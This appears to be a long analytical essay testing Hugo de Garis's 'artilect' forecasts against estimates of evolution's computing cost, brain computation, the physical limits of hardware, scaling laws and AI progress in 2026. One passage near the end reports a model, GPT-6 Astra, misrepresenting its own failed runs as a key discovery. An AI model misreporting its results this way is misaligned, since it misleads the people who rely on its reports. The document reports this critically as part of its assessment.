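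Finally, if Earth was lucky to produce intelligence, one rerun of evolution may not be enough. Erdil thought that allowing for luck would multiply the computation needed by at most a million. He also saw a case for no increase, if the most important abilities appeared in the past ten million years, which is too short a time for many hard steps. His upper limit relies on a particular model of how common civilisations are. If only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces intelligence, none of the reductions in computation discussed here would be nearly enough.

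### What follows for evolved circuits

The estimates allow for an evolutionary search that could find a mind in principle but would be hopeless in practice. De Garis needed a search that people could complete without the planet and hundreds of millions of years that natural evolution had.

The evolutionary argument also provides no reason to favour chips over software. Natural evolution worked on living cells, which are no more like an FPGA than like a computer program. If the argument succeeds, it supports evolving simulated networks just as well. The case for hardware then depends mainly on speed. The CAM-Brain Machine was about 750 times faster than the computer it replaced, which is valuable to an experimenter but is a gain of less than three orders of magnitude. Even the much faster imaginary machine would need a further speedup of more than eleven orders of magnitude to rerun evolution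 in ten years.

The number of trials is just as daunting. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. The CAM-Brain Machine could test about 11,000 modules a second at its top speed. Testing 10^30 modules, the low end of Baum's estimate, would take about three billion billion years, and each module would have at most 1,152 neurons.

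Physical chips do have one advantage over software, which is that nobody has to simulate their physics, as Thompson's tone discriminator showed. The same is true of a robot in a real room. But the real world can't be sped up, which is why de Garis's group had to evolve the kitten's movements in simulation. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that evolving robots in the real world might take millions of years to repeat important developments. Simulating the world instead takes computing power, and a fast chip for the brain handles only part of the computation.

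De Garis also departed from natural evolution by planning to evolve modules separately and have people connect them. Natural selection acted on whole animals, whose brains had to work as a unit, so its success is little evidence that his method could produce a brain.

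## How far beyond a human brain could hardware go?

Hardware can probably go far beyond the human brain, though not nearly as far as de Garis claimed. The fastest supercomputer already does more arithmetic per second than a brain needs by most estimates, and ordinary computing is still far from its physical limits. De Garis's hand-held artilect, with a trillion trillion times the brain's processing rate, would need every atom to switch at almost the highest speed that ordinary matter allows, while giving off almost no heat. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, or whether it is possible.

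### How much computing does a brain do?

In his 2008 paper, de Garis gets the brain's processing rate by multiplying his round numbers for neurons and for synapses per neuron by about 10 bits a second, the most that he thinks each synapse can signal:

10^11 × 10^4 × 10 = 10^16 bits a second

The more recent estimate of 100 trillion synapses would lower this to 10^15. The MIT physicist Seth Lloyd also guessed 10^15 in *How Fast, How Small, and How Powerful?* (2001), starting from only ten billion neurons.

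Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, compared a synapse count like de Garis's with two other methods. One starts from the retina, whose work is fairly well understood. Merkle assumed that each of its million output fibres carries a signal that is computed 100 times a second, with about 100 additions each time, which makes 10^10 additions a second. The brain has 100 to 10,000 times as many cells as the retina, so the estimate for the whole brain is 10^12 to 10^14 additions a second.

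Merkle's other method starts from energy. In an insulated nerve fibre, a signal jumps between gaps in the insulation, about a millimetre at a time. Each jump discharges a patch of membrane that acts as a small capacitor:

½ × (9 × 10^-13 farads) × (0.11 volts)² ≈ 5 × 10^-15 joules

If the brain uses 10 watts for signalling, it can power at most 2 × 10^15 jumps a second. Merkle estimated that a signal passes about one synapse per millimetre, so he applied the same limit to synapse operations. He concluded that the brain performs between 10^13 and 10^16 operations a second.

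In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated how much arithmetic a computer would need to do to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and gave his estimates in floating-point operations, which add, subtract, multiply or divide two numbers written in a form of scientific notation. He found 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second plausible, and thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough. He gave less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10^21. He warned that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question and that the experts he consulted may have leaned towards low figures.

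A floating-point operation is a much bigger unit than a bit flip. Standard scientific computing uses numbers with 53 significant binary digits. Multiplying two of them by long multiplication would take 53 × 53, or about 2,800, one-bit products and a similar number of one-bit additions. A chip therefore needs roughly 10,000 elementary logic operations for one multiplication.

De Garis measures the brain in yet another unit, the number of bits that cross its synapses. This leaves out the weighting and adding of signals, which a digital machine must flip many bits to imitate. Frank's *Physical Limits of Computing* describes ordinary processors of the early 2000s with about 30 million logic gates running at a billion cycles a second. They could perform up to 3 × 10^16 bit operations a second, so by a straight count of bits, a desktop computer's peak rate was already three times de Garis's figure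 for the brain. A fairer unit might reduce the artilect's advantage by four orders of magnitude, which matters a lot when judging today's machines but little when the claimed advantage is 24 orders.

LineShine, the Shenzhen supercomputer that ran the human-sized CerebroSim simulation, ranked first in the June 2026 TOP500 list (TOP500, 2026). It performed 2.2 × 10^18 floating-point operations a second on the list's main test. That is 2,200 times the 10^15 that Carlsmith thought was probably enough and 22 times the top of his plausible range, but less than 1/400 of 10^21.

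The main test gives a high figure because it keeps the processors busy with dense blocks of arithmetic. On another test, which depends more on fetching data from memory, LineShine reached only 2.2 × 10^16 operations per second. CerebroSim ran at about the same rate. A brain-like network also has to look up a great many connections, so the lower figure may be the better guide. It is still 22 times Carlsmith's 10^15. Machines can therefore probably already do more computation per second than a brain, although the brain needs only 20 watts.

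### The artilect's numbers

De Garis imagined a hand-held device with a trillion trillion (10^24) atoms, each storing one bit. He assumed that each atom could flip once every femtosecond, or quadrillionth of a second. That gives 10^39 flips a second, which he rounded up to 10^40. The rounded figure is reasonable for a hand-held object, since an apple, which is mostly water, contains about 10^25 atoms. Dividing 10^40 by the brain's 10^16 gives the artilect a 10^24-fold advantage.

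De Garis's figures for an asteroid-sized artilect are inconsistent. *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001) gives the asteroid 10^36 atoms and 10^55 flips a second, although that many atoms would produce only 10^51. His book from the same year gives it 10^40 atoms, which would produce 10^55. By 2008 the figure was 10^52.

The atom counts are also too low for the asteroids he described in 2001, which were hundreds of kilometres across. Rock has about 3 × 10^25 atoms per kilogram, so 10^40 atoms would make an asteroid only about six kilometres wide. An asteroid 200 kilometres wide would have more than 10^44 atoms, so on his own assumptions he could have claimed thousands of times more.

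In the book, de Garis also compares memory. He assumes that a brain has 10^10 neurons and that simulating each one takes a trillion bits, which he thinks may be more than necessary. An asteroid with 10^40 bits could then hold 10^18 simulated brains. By processing rate, the same asteroid would equal 10^39 brains. Most of the artilect's advantage therefore comes from assuming that every atom constantly flips as fast as it can.

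De Garis thought even these numbers were too small, because an artilect would be a quantum computer and could handle 2^N possibilities at once with N quantum bits. The obstacle, as with his hope of scoring every genotype at once, is reading out the answer. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) mentions a quantum method that searches n items in about √n steps. Searching all 1,800-bit strings for Thompson's tone discriminator this way would still take about 2^900 steps, or roughly 8 × 10^270. At 10^55 steps a second, that would take far longer than the age of the universe. Quantum computers offer greater gains on some other problems, such as factoring large numbers, but it is unclear how much they would help with thinking in general.

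### One bit on every atom

De Garis forecast storage of one bit per atom by about 2020, but laboratories had already achieved this on a tiny scale before he wrote his book. Lloyd pointed out in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that small quantum computers, with fewer than ten quantum bits, already stored information on individual atoms and nuclei. He saw no physical reason why much larger ones should be impossible.

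Products on sale are still far from this density. A one-terabyte memory card holds 8 × 10^12 bits and weighs about a quarter of a gram, so it has around 10^22 atoms, or roughly a billion for every bit. Reaching one atom per bit would take 30 more doublings in density, or 60 years at one doubling every two years.

Frank extended industry projections from around the time of de Garis's book and found that wires would approach the width of an atom in about 2040 to 2050, if the trend lasted that long, so these projections didn't point to 2020 either. Some insulating layers in experimental chips were already only a few atoms thick and could not get thinner. Lloyd called Moore's law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature", and said it would eventually break down.

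An atom could store more than one bit. By Frank's count, the spin of a nucleus can store one bit, the electrons could hold a few more, and the choice of isotope could add as many as eight. But he would be surprised if stable, retrievable storage exceeded about ten bits per cubic ångström, roughly the volume of a hydrogen atom, within the next hundred years.

A working memory also needs parts that write and read the bits. Sandberg cites a design by Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, that would need about ten atoms per bit, including these parts. Reading 10^23 bits one after another, at a trillion a second, would take more than 3,000 years, so the memory would need a huge number of output channels working at once.

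### A quadrillion flips a second

De Garis's switching speed is about as high as ordinary matter can go. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for a system to change from one distinguishable state to another:

minimum time = h / 4E

Here h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds, and E is the energy available for the change. An electron with one electronvolt of energy, an energy typical of chemical reactions, can switch at most about 10^15 times a second. Sandberg adds that at higher rates the energy exceeds the strength of chemical bonds, so the device starts to break up.

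Lloyd multiplied 10^15 operations a second by the roughly 10^25 nuclei in a kilogram of ordinary matter and got 10^40, the same figure as de Garis. A later calculation, in *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, gives a limit ten times lower, 10^39, for this kind of computer working in serial mode. De Garis's figure is therefore reasonable as an upper limit, but he used it as a forecast, and a physical limit is little help in predicting what will be built.

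Lloyd's best-known limit is higher still because he assumes that a computer could use all the energy in its mass. By Einstein's E = mc², one kilogram contains 9 × 10^16 joules, which would allow 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. In the early 1960s, Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit of about 2 × 10^50 bits a second per kilogram. Lloyd notes that critics accused Bremermann of misinterpreting the relation between energy and time in quantum mechanics. Lloyd's calculation relies on a later theorem about average energy.

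No one could use a machine that ran at Lloyd's limit. The memory of his one-kilogram computer would be a plasma at nearly 600 million degrees, which he compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, correcting the errors would require 4 × 10^26 watts, about the output of the Sun.

### The cost of erasing a bit

Heat is a more immediate obstacle. An AND gate that outputs 0 has lost information, because its inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10 and the output doesn't show which. But the basic laws of physics never turn two different states of an isolated system into the same one, so the lost information must end up in the random motion of the surrounding molecules, which is heat.

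In the 1960s Rolf Landauer worked out the least heat that this can release. For each erased bit, it is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature:

1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^-21 joules

This is tiny, but the hand-held artilect would flip 10^40 bits a second. If every flip erased a bit, it would give off about 3 × 10^19 watts, some 170 times the power of all the sunlight reaching Earth. An asteroid-sized artilect making 10^52 flips a second would need the output of about 70,000 Suns. De Garis knew about this problem and wrote that conventional circuits at atomic density would explode.

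Frank started instead from the power a desktop computer could use. At room temperature, 100 watts can erase at most 3.5 × 10^22 bits a second. Based on the trends of the early 2000s, he expected ordinary chips to get close to this limit in about 35 years. Merkle had hoped for a desktop machine that could perform 10^25 gate operations a second, which he thought would match a billion to a trillion people. If each operation erased a bit, the machine would give off at least 29 kilowatts of heat, about as much as ten electric kettles.

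The brain also uses far more energy than the Landauer limit requires. One of Merkle's millimetre jumps takes more than a million times the energy needed to erase a bit, so the limit leaves plenty of room for a more efficient machine. It also puts a rough ceiling on how much computation the brain can do, since 20 watts at body temperature is enough to erase about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Carlsmith used similar reasoning to argue that matching the brain is unlikely to take more arithmetic than its energy use suggests, though he doesn't consider the argument conclusive.

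### Computing without erasing

De Garis's answer to the heat problem was reversible computing, which he ranked among the greatest scientific discoveries of the twentieth century. A reversible gate's outputs contain enough information to work out its inputs. The Toffoli gate, for example, has three inputs and three outputs. The first two bits pass through unchanged, and the third flips only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it comes out as the AND of the first two, and no information is lost because the gate also outputs both original bits.

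A long calculation built this way leaves many unwanted bits behind, and deleting them would release the heat after all. In 1973 Charles Bennett of IBM found a way round this. The computer runs the calculation forwards, copies the answer into blank memory, then runs the calculation backwards until the leftover bits return to their starting values. This takes about twice as long and needs some extra memory, but in principle it erases nothing until somebody clears the answer.

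In practice, reversible circuits save the most energy when they run slowly. Charging a wire pushes a current through its resistance, and the heat produced each second depends on the square of the current. If the charging takes twice as long, the current halves and the heat produced each second falls to a quarter. Because the heating lasts twice as long, the total heat per operation halves. A chip that runs 100 times more slowly therefore wastes a hundredth as much energy per operation and uses a ten-thousandth of the power. With the power used by the original chip, an engineer could run 10,000 of these slow chips and get 100 times as many operations per second.

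This trade-off suits work that divides into many parts, but it doesn't help de Garis, who needed every atom to switch at top speed and give off no heat. Quantum mechanics doesn't rule that out for a perfectly controlled system, though Lloyd says such control would be difficult to achieve. Real devices also leak some energy all the time, so, as Frank points out, slowing a given technology down eventually stops being worthwhile.

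Frank and his colleagues at MIT built four test chips between 1996 and 1999. Three were fully reversible in design: a 12-bit processor, an array of 400 simple one-bit processing elements and a small memory. In principle, their energy use per operation could fall towards zero as they ran more slowly. Frank concluded that designing a real computer from reversible logic was not especially difficult.

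The chips didn't show whether a complete machine could get below the Landauer limit. Such a machine needs an accurate timing signal that recovers nearly all its energy, and Frank knew of no design detailed enough to show that this would work on a large scale. Some sceptics suspect that any method of getting below the limit must have a crippling drawback, such as hardware that works only once. Frank found their arguments unconvincing but considered the question open.

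Even a perfect reversible computer would have to correct errors. Correction erases information because it turns several possible wrong states into one right state. Suppose a fan can keep the hand-held artilect cool while it gives off 100 watts. The artilect can then erase 3.5 × 10^22 bits a second while making 10^40 flips a second. If each correction erases one bit, no more than about one flip in 300 quadrillion can go wrong.

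That standard is hard to meet with atoms at room temperature. Sandberg explains that the chance of heat knocking a bit into the wrong state falls exponentially as the energy barrier between its two states rises, in proportion to e^(−E/kT). A barrier as strong as a typical chemical bond, about 10^-19 joules, gives a factor of roughly three in 100 billion. If the error rate per flip is close to that, it is about ten million times too high. Cooling the device would help a lot, but it would not stop errors from other causes, such as cosmic rays.

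Dealing with the outside world also produces heat. A machine with cameras constantly takes in new information, and it can't run the world backwards to get rid of that information. It must either keep adding memory or erase information, which produces heat.

The heat a computer gives off limits its size as well as its speed. A sphere produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface, so a bigger sphere gets hotter. De Garis wrote that heatless circuits could, in principle, grow without limit. Sandberg calculates that if a solid sphere gives off one watt per cubic metre and must stay below 600 kelvin, its radius can't exceed about 22 kilometres. A human body gives off more than a thousand times as much heat per cubic metre. Pipes and large radiators would allow a bigger machine, but they would use some of the material that de Garis counted as memory.

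### Waiting for signals

De Garis also claimed that an asteroid-sized artilect would think a million times faster than we do. Nerve signals travel at a few hundred metres a second at most, while electronic signals can approach the speed of light, 300 million metres a second. At that rate, he calculated, an artilect with merely human intelligence could finish a four-year PhD in 30 seconds. If it spread the work over its whole brain, it would need only picoseconds, or trillionths of a second.

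This ignores the distance that the signals have to travel. Sandberg uses a simple ratio to compare signal delays with the speed of a system's parts:

delay ratio = length / (signal speed × time for one step)

For a human brain, he assumes a length of 0.1 metres, a signal speed of 100 metres a second and a step of one millisecond. The ratio is 1, so a signal can cross the brain in about the time a neuron takes to respond.

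Light takes one millisecond to travel 300 kilometres. Signals crossing an asteroid of that width would travel three million times as fast as in Sandberg's brain, but also three million times as far, so the asteroid could exchange information from side to side no faster than a brain does, even if its parts were extremely fast. To be a million times faster and keep the brain's delay ratio, a machine could be no more than 30 centimetres wide. Light travels only 0.3 millimetres in a picosecond, so the parts of an asteroid could not work together on a PhD in that time.

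Delay is a problem even for the hand-held artilect. Light takes about a quarter of a nanosecond to cross an apple-sized device, and in that time each atom could flip about 250,000 times. Most of the artilect's computing would therefore have to rely on information from very close by.

Sandberg replies that a mind doesn't need all its parts to work in step. In people, fast local systems handle much of perception and movement, while the brain as a whole takes hundreds of milliseconds to act. A very large artificial mind might have more such layers, with the slowest at the top. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that an asteroid could not be one mind at all, but accepting it means giving up the idea of a single train of thought running a million times faster across the whole asteroid.

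Closely packed parts also have trouble exchanging signals by light. Frank considered components a nanometre across that exchange 100 billion bits a second through each square nanometre. Doing this with light would take about a megawatt per square centimetre, as much as an object at about 14,000 kelvin radiates, and would melt the computer. Electrons or atoms could carry the same traffic without this problem, but they travel slower than light.

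The connections take up space too. Sandberg sketched a computer called Zeus, a diamond sphere 9,000 kilometres in radius with nearly twice the mass of the Earth. Its processing and memory units form an outer layer only about 1.35 kilometres thick. Optical links fill the rest of the sphere, which has roughly 2,200 times the volume of that layer. At a temperature of 4 kelvin, Zeus could radiate ten billion watts and erase 2.6 × 10^32 bits a second. That is less than a thirty-millionth of the number of bit flips a second that de Garis expected from a handheld object.

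### How much room is left?

A more cautious estimate assumes no reversible computing, atomic storage or exotic physics. At room temperature, Frank's 100-watt machine can perform at most 3.5 × 10^22 bit-erasing operations a second. If one floating-point operation takes 10,000 of them, the machine can do 3.5 × 10^18 floating-point operations a second, somewhat more than LineShine does on its main test.

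Reliable circuits would fall short of this. A bit protected by a barrier of only kT ln 2 would be too noisy to use, since the Boltzmann factor, e^(−0.693), is one half. A barrier of 40 kT reduces that factor to about four in a billion billion. A conventional circuit that dissipated 40 kT per operation would use nearly 60 times the Landauer minimum. The table shows how many human brains the 100-watt machine could match in raw arithmetic, depending on how much a brain needs.

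| Operations a second needed to match a brain | Brains matched at the Landauer limit | Brains matched at 40 kT per bit operation |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 350,000 | 6,000 |
| 10^15 | 3,500 | 60 |
| 10^17 | 35 | 0.6 |
| 10^21 | 0.0035 | 0.00006 |

Using Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, a machine that uses five times as much power as a brain could do the arithmetic of between 60 and 3,500 brains. The uncertainty about the brain is much larger than that about the chip. At the top of Carlsmith's plausible range, the more reliable version of the machine wouldn't quite match one brain.

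A machine can also use far more power than a brain. A 100-megawatt data centre has a million times the power of the desktop machine, so every figure in the table would rise a millionfold. Carlsmith's 10^15 would then give between 60 million and 3.5 billion brains' worth of arithmetic, and even the lowest figure in the table would be about 60. Some of this capacity would be used to move data, as it is in LineShine, and engineers have yet to make chips that efficient. Lower-precision arithmetic would raise the figures, because it needs far fewer bit operations than the 10,000 assumed here.

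Hardware could therefore far exceed the brain even without de Garis's most doubtful assumptions. But 3.5 billion is almost 15 orders of magnitude short of the trillion trillion he promised in a hand-held device, and reaching even 3.5 billion takes a data centre. Reversible computing might close some of that gap, depending on whether anyone can build the timing system that Frank was looking for and on how rarely errors occur at the atomic scale.

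## Would far more computing make a greater mind?

More computing tends to make AI systems more capable, but only when people have a training method that can use it and enough data. De Garis didn't think capacity was sufficient. In the introduction to his 2008 paper, he promises to prove that artilects will have mental capacities trillions of trillions of times ours, but he then calculates a rate of bit flips. He goes on to say that the machine would be godlike "if the artilect can be made intelligent". He hoped that a future "intelligence theory" would explain why people are smarter than apes and how to go further. He had no such theory, and there is still no theory for converting a number of bit flips into a level of intelligence.

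### Faster, more numerous or better

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways a machine could surpass people. It could do everything a person can do, but much faster. It could consist of many minds that together achieve far more than any existing group. Or it could think better, as people think better than chimpanzees.

Extra computing almost directly increases how fast a program can run and how many copies can run at once. A machine with a million times the capacity can run a million copies of the same program, or run one copy much faster if the work divides up well, but neither changes the program itself.

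Circuit testing shows how little a millionfold speedup can help. Each extra input doubles the time that full testing takes, so a computer a million times faster could handle only 20 more inputs in the same time, because 2^20 is about a million. Vasicek and Sekanina's formal check helped far more, making it possible to work on circuits with more than 2,000 inputs on ordinary computers.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made a similar point about minds in 1993, when he asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. Presumably it would not, but a person with a thousand years to think could learn mathematics, notice mistakes and perhaps invent the formal check. Extra speed can make a mind better if it can already learn and test its own ideas.

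Large groups of AI agents give some evidence about whether greater numbers help. In September 2026 OpenAI set roughly 10,000 agents to work on a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, and they solved it in about a week at a cost of "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). However, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician working on closely related questions, publicly asked whether OpenAI had followed a research direction it learned about from his work. If it did, the number of agents explains less of the success.

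A large group of AI agents produced less original research than people did in an experiment described in Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work*. Over 12 weeks, 936 agents wrote 936 studies, mostly about AI itself, on broad themes that people had chosen. In blind comparisons with recent human papers, the agents' studies scored higher for rigour and clarity. But 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 20% of the agents'. Left to themselves, the agents tended to converge on small variations on existing tests.

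### What a scaling law predicts

The best evidence that capacity matters comes from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. Their loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula:

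loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The 1.69 stands for the part of the text that no model of this kind could predict. Other researchers later refitted the data and got somewhat different constants, but kept the form of the equation.

The formula predicts how best to divide a given amount of computing, which is roughly proportional to N × D, between model size and training text. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the formula predicts a loss of 1.99. With about the same computing, a model a quarter of the size could train on 1.4 trillion tokens, and the predicted loss falls to 1.94. Hoffmann and colleagues built that model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on most tasks. On an exam covering 57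 subjects, it scored about 67.5%, against 60% for Gopher.

The formula also predicts steeply diminishing returns. Halving the second term takes 7.7 times as many parameters, and halving the third takes about 12 times as much text, so halving both takes roughly 91 times as much computing. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that new AI computing capacity has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the largest training runs grew at that rate, a 91-fold increase would take about five years.

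We can put de Garis's numbers into this formula, although nobody should trust it so far outside the range where it was fitted. A trillion trillion times Chinchilla's computing would lower the predicted loss only from 1.94 to about 1.69. The model would also need around 10^25 tokens of training text, which is more than everyone who has ever lived could have spoken. An artilect would therefore have to learn from something else, such as experiments, simulations or its own checked work, and the formula doesn't predict how well that would go.

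### From loss to ability

A small fall in loss can matter a great deal. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the losses of the company's models on a fixed set of data they had not trained on. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could usefully reason in steps. Models below 0.8 had powerful abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. The data came from OpenAI's own codebase, so these figures aren't comparable with Chinchilla's. The breakthroughs in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. As the loss fell from 0.99 to 0.76, the typical probability the models gave to the right next token rose from 37% to 47%.

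Pachocki stresses that nobody had predicted mathematical ability would appear at a loss of 0.76. He expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be. Scaling laws forecast the loss fairly well for a fixed training recipe, but not which abilities come with it, and a greater mind would depend on those abilities.

The training recipe hasn't stayed fixed either. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI credits the change mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to AI's help with the research. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the acceleration is a quirk of how the loss was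 measured, and OpenAI concedes that its test set is small.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that in the same data the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, yet the later model was far more capable. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from what happens after the first stage of training, especially from teaching models to reason at length before they answer. Those methods also use a lot of computing, but a single measure of prediction doesn't capture them.

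### Elephants, macaws and people

More neurons do not necessarily make a greater mind. In *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014), Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human total. About 98% of them were in the cerebellum, where they may help to control the trunk. The elephant's cerebral cortex weighed twice as much as a human one but had only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with about 16 billion in ours.

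Counting only the neurons in the cortex, or its counterpart in birds, gives a better match with ability. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues found in 2016 that a blue-and-yellow macaw has about 1.9 billion neurons in this part of its brain, slightly more than a macaque monkey, although the monkey's brain is several times as heavy. Birds' neurons are small and tightly packed, which may partly explain why a crow can bend a wire into a hook.

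Behavioural tests also give some support to the idea that capacity matters. In *The evolution of self-control*, Evan MacLean and colleagues (2014) tested 36 species on simple problems. In one, an animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube, then had to do the same with a transparent tube instead of grabbing straight at the food. Species with bigger brains generally did better. But when other researchers gave ravens the tube task, the birds did as well as great apes, though their brains weigh less than a twentieth as much.

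Whales are harder to explain. By one estimate, a long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, roughly twice as many as a person, so a count of cortical neurons doesn't put people at the top. Whales may be cleverer than we can tell, since they have no hands or writing to show it with, or their neurons may do less than ours or do something else.

Among people, too, brain size is only weakly related to intelligence. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) combined 88 studies and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence test scores, which, when squared, means that volume is associated with about 6% of the variation in scores. People 50,000 years ago had brains about as big as ours, but none of them could have solved a quadratic equation, because they lacked thousands of years of later discoveries and the schools that teach them. This is like training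 a machine on far worse data with much the same hardware.

### What turns computing into ability

The computer scientist Rich Sutton gave the best-known defence of raw computing in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, researchers repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs and were beaten by general methods that used more computing. The history supports him, but the methods he praises are search and learning, which can use extra computing to produce better results. A bigger machine would not have helped a program without such a method. The human-sized simulation in Shenzhen probably had enough computing for a brain, by Carlsmith's estimate, but it produced no intelligent behaviour.

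Algorithms have also improved quickly. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, eight years of better algorithms equal a 4,000-fold increase in computing. Gains from algorithms and computing are hard to separate, because researchers often need large computers to find out which ideas work. Ho and colleagues attributed more of the overall progress to bigger training runs than to better algorithms.

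Feedback may matter as much as either. Mathematics is an unusually good subject for a machine because a program such as Lean can check every step of a formal proof, so a correct proof can be recognized even after an agent has made a million mistakes. Most research can't be checked this way. In the experiment with 936 agents, Times Higher Education reports, AI reviewers that read only the text of a paper missed faults that running its code revealed. Fitness functions have the same problem, since a search can only be as good as the test used to judge its results.

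Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a trial in which extra computing helped little. They asked leading models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars in chip time, but their best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. The models had a goal they could measure and mainly lacked a good enough idea, though the trial covered only one technique.

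Such weaknesses can disappear quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has models play a complicated board game eight times for practice and then twice for a score. It originally found that practice didn't help. Since the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best models have scored above the median human player on average, and sometimes as well as the top players.

### Where AI stands at the end of 2026

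Machines have already passed people in some fields. In May 2026 a model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. OpenAI says it was a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for mathematics. Melanie Wood, one of the mathematicians who examined the proof, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that it contained ideas very similar to some in the literature, without crediting them. That makes the proof less original, but nobody else had found the result.

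OpenAI announced much bigger results in October. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* reports that the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how waves spread and focus. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI announces three 'major' scientific discoveries in math, computer science and physics* explains that the proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture in all dimensions. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that another result refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption, used in hundreds of computer science papers, about how hard certain problems are.

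In November, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The first version of the proof in Lean ran to 17.4 million lines, too many for any person to check by hand. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

The same generation of models still can't do the job of an office researcher. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six of them on tasks from Epoch AI's work, such as planning a research project or designing a chart. None met the standard for employees on any task, not even Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's benchmark index.

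In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models in an earlier round of the test met 65% of the requirements on average. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran an experiment on other models but limited their answers to too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key discovery about the models' abilities, a mistake a careful student would have caught. But Hong and colleagues had to drop one simple charting task because a model now usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch has partly automated that work.

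OpenAI's internal figures are similarly uneven. Its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). They succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Staff credit people with most of the key ideas behind the latest models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that popular forecasts, which rely on benchmarks, greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He has a good point about the gap, but the agents are still improving, since their success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in about seven months.

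Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, calls this "Jagged AGI" in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He thinks the newest models almost qualify but still fall well behind people in some areas. A single number for how far a machine exceeds a human mind, like de Garis's trillion trillion, makes little sense when the same system can prove the Riemann hypothesis and misread its own failed experiment.

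### What this means for de Garis's route

De Garis wrote in 2008 that because brains are so complex, "an evolutionary engineering approach will be needed" to build artilects. The systems that now outdo mathematicians run on conventional, engineer-designed chips and learned mainly by gradient training. Their artificial neurons borrow loosely from biology, without spikes or copied wiring. Machines can therefore reach superhuman ability in at least some fields without evolved hardware or a close imitation of the brain, which counts heavily against his claim that evolution is necessary. Their success also supports his broader expectation that machines could surpass people, which many of his contemporaries found absurd.

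He could reply that closing the remaining gaps requires evolution or neuroscience. That is possible, but the gaps that have closed so far, in mathematics and in learning a board game, closed without either. A better reply would be that evolution contributed indirectly, because these models learned from an enormous quantity of writing by people, whose brains natural selection had produced. De Garis wanted to create a mind starting from random strings, and no AI company has tried to start there.

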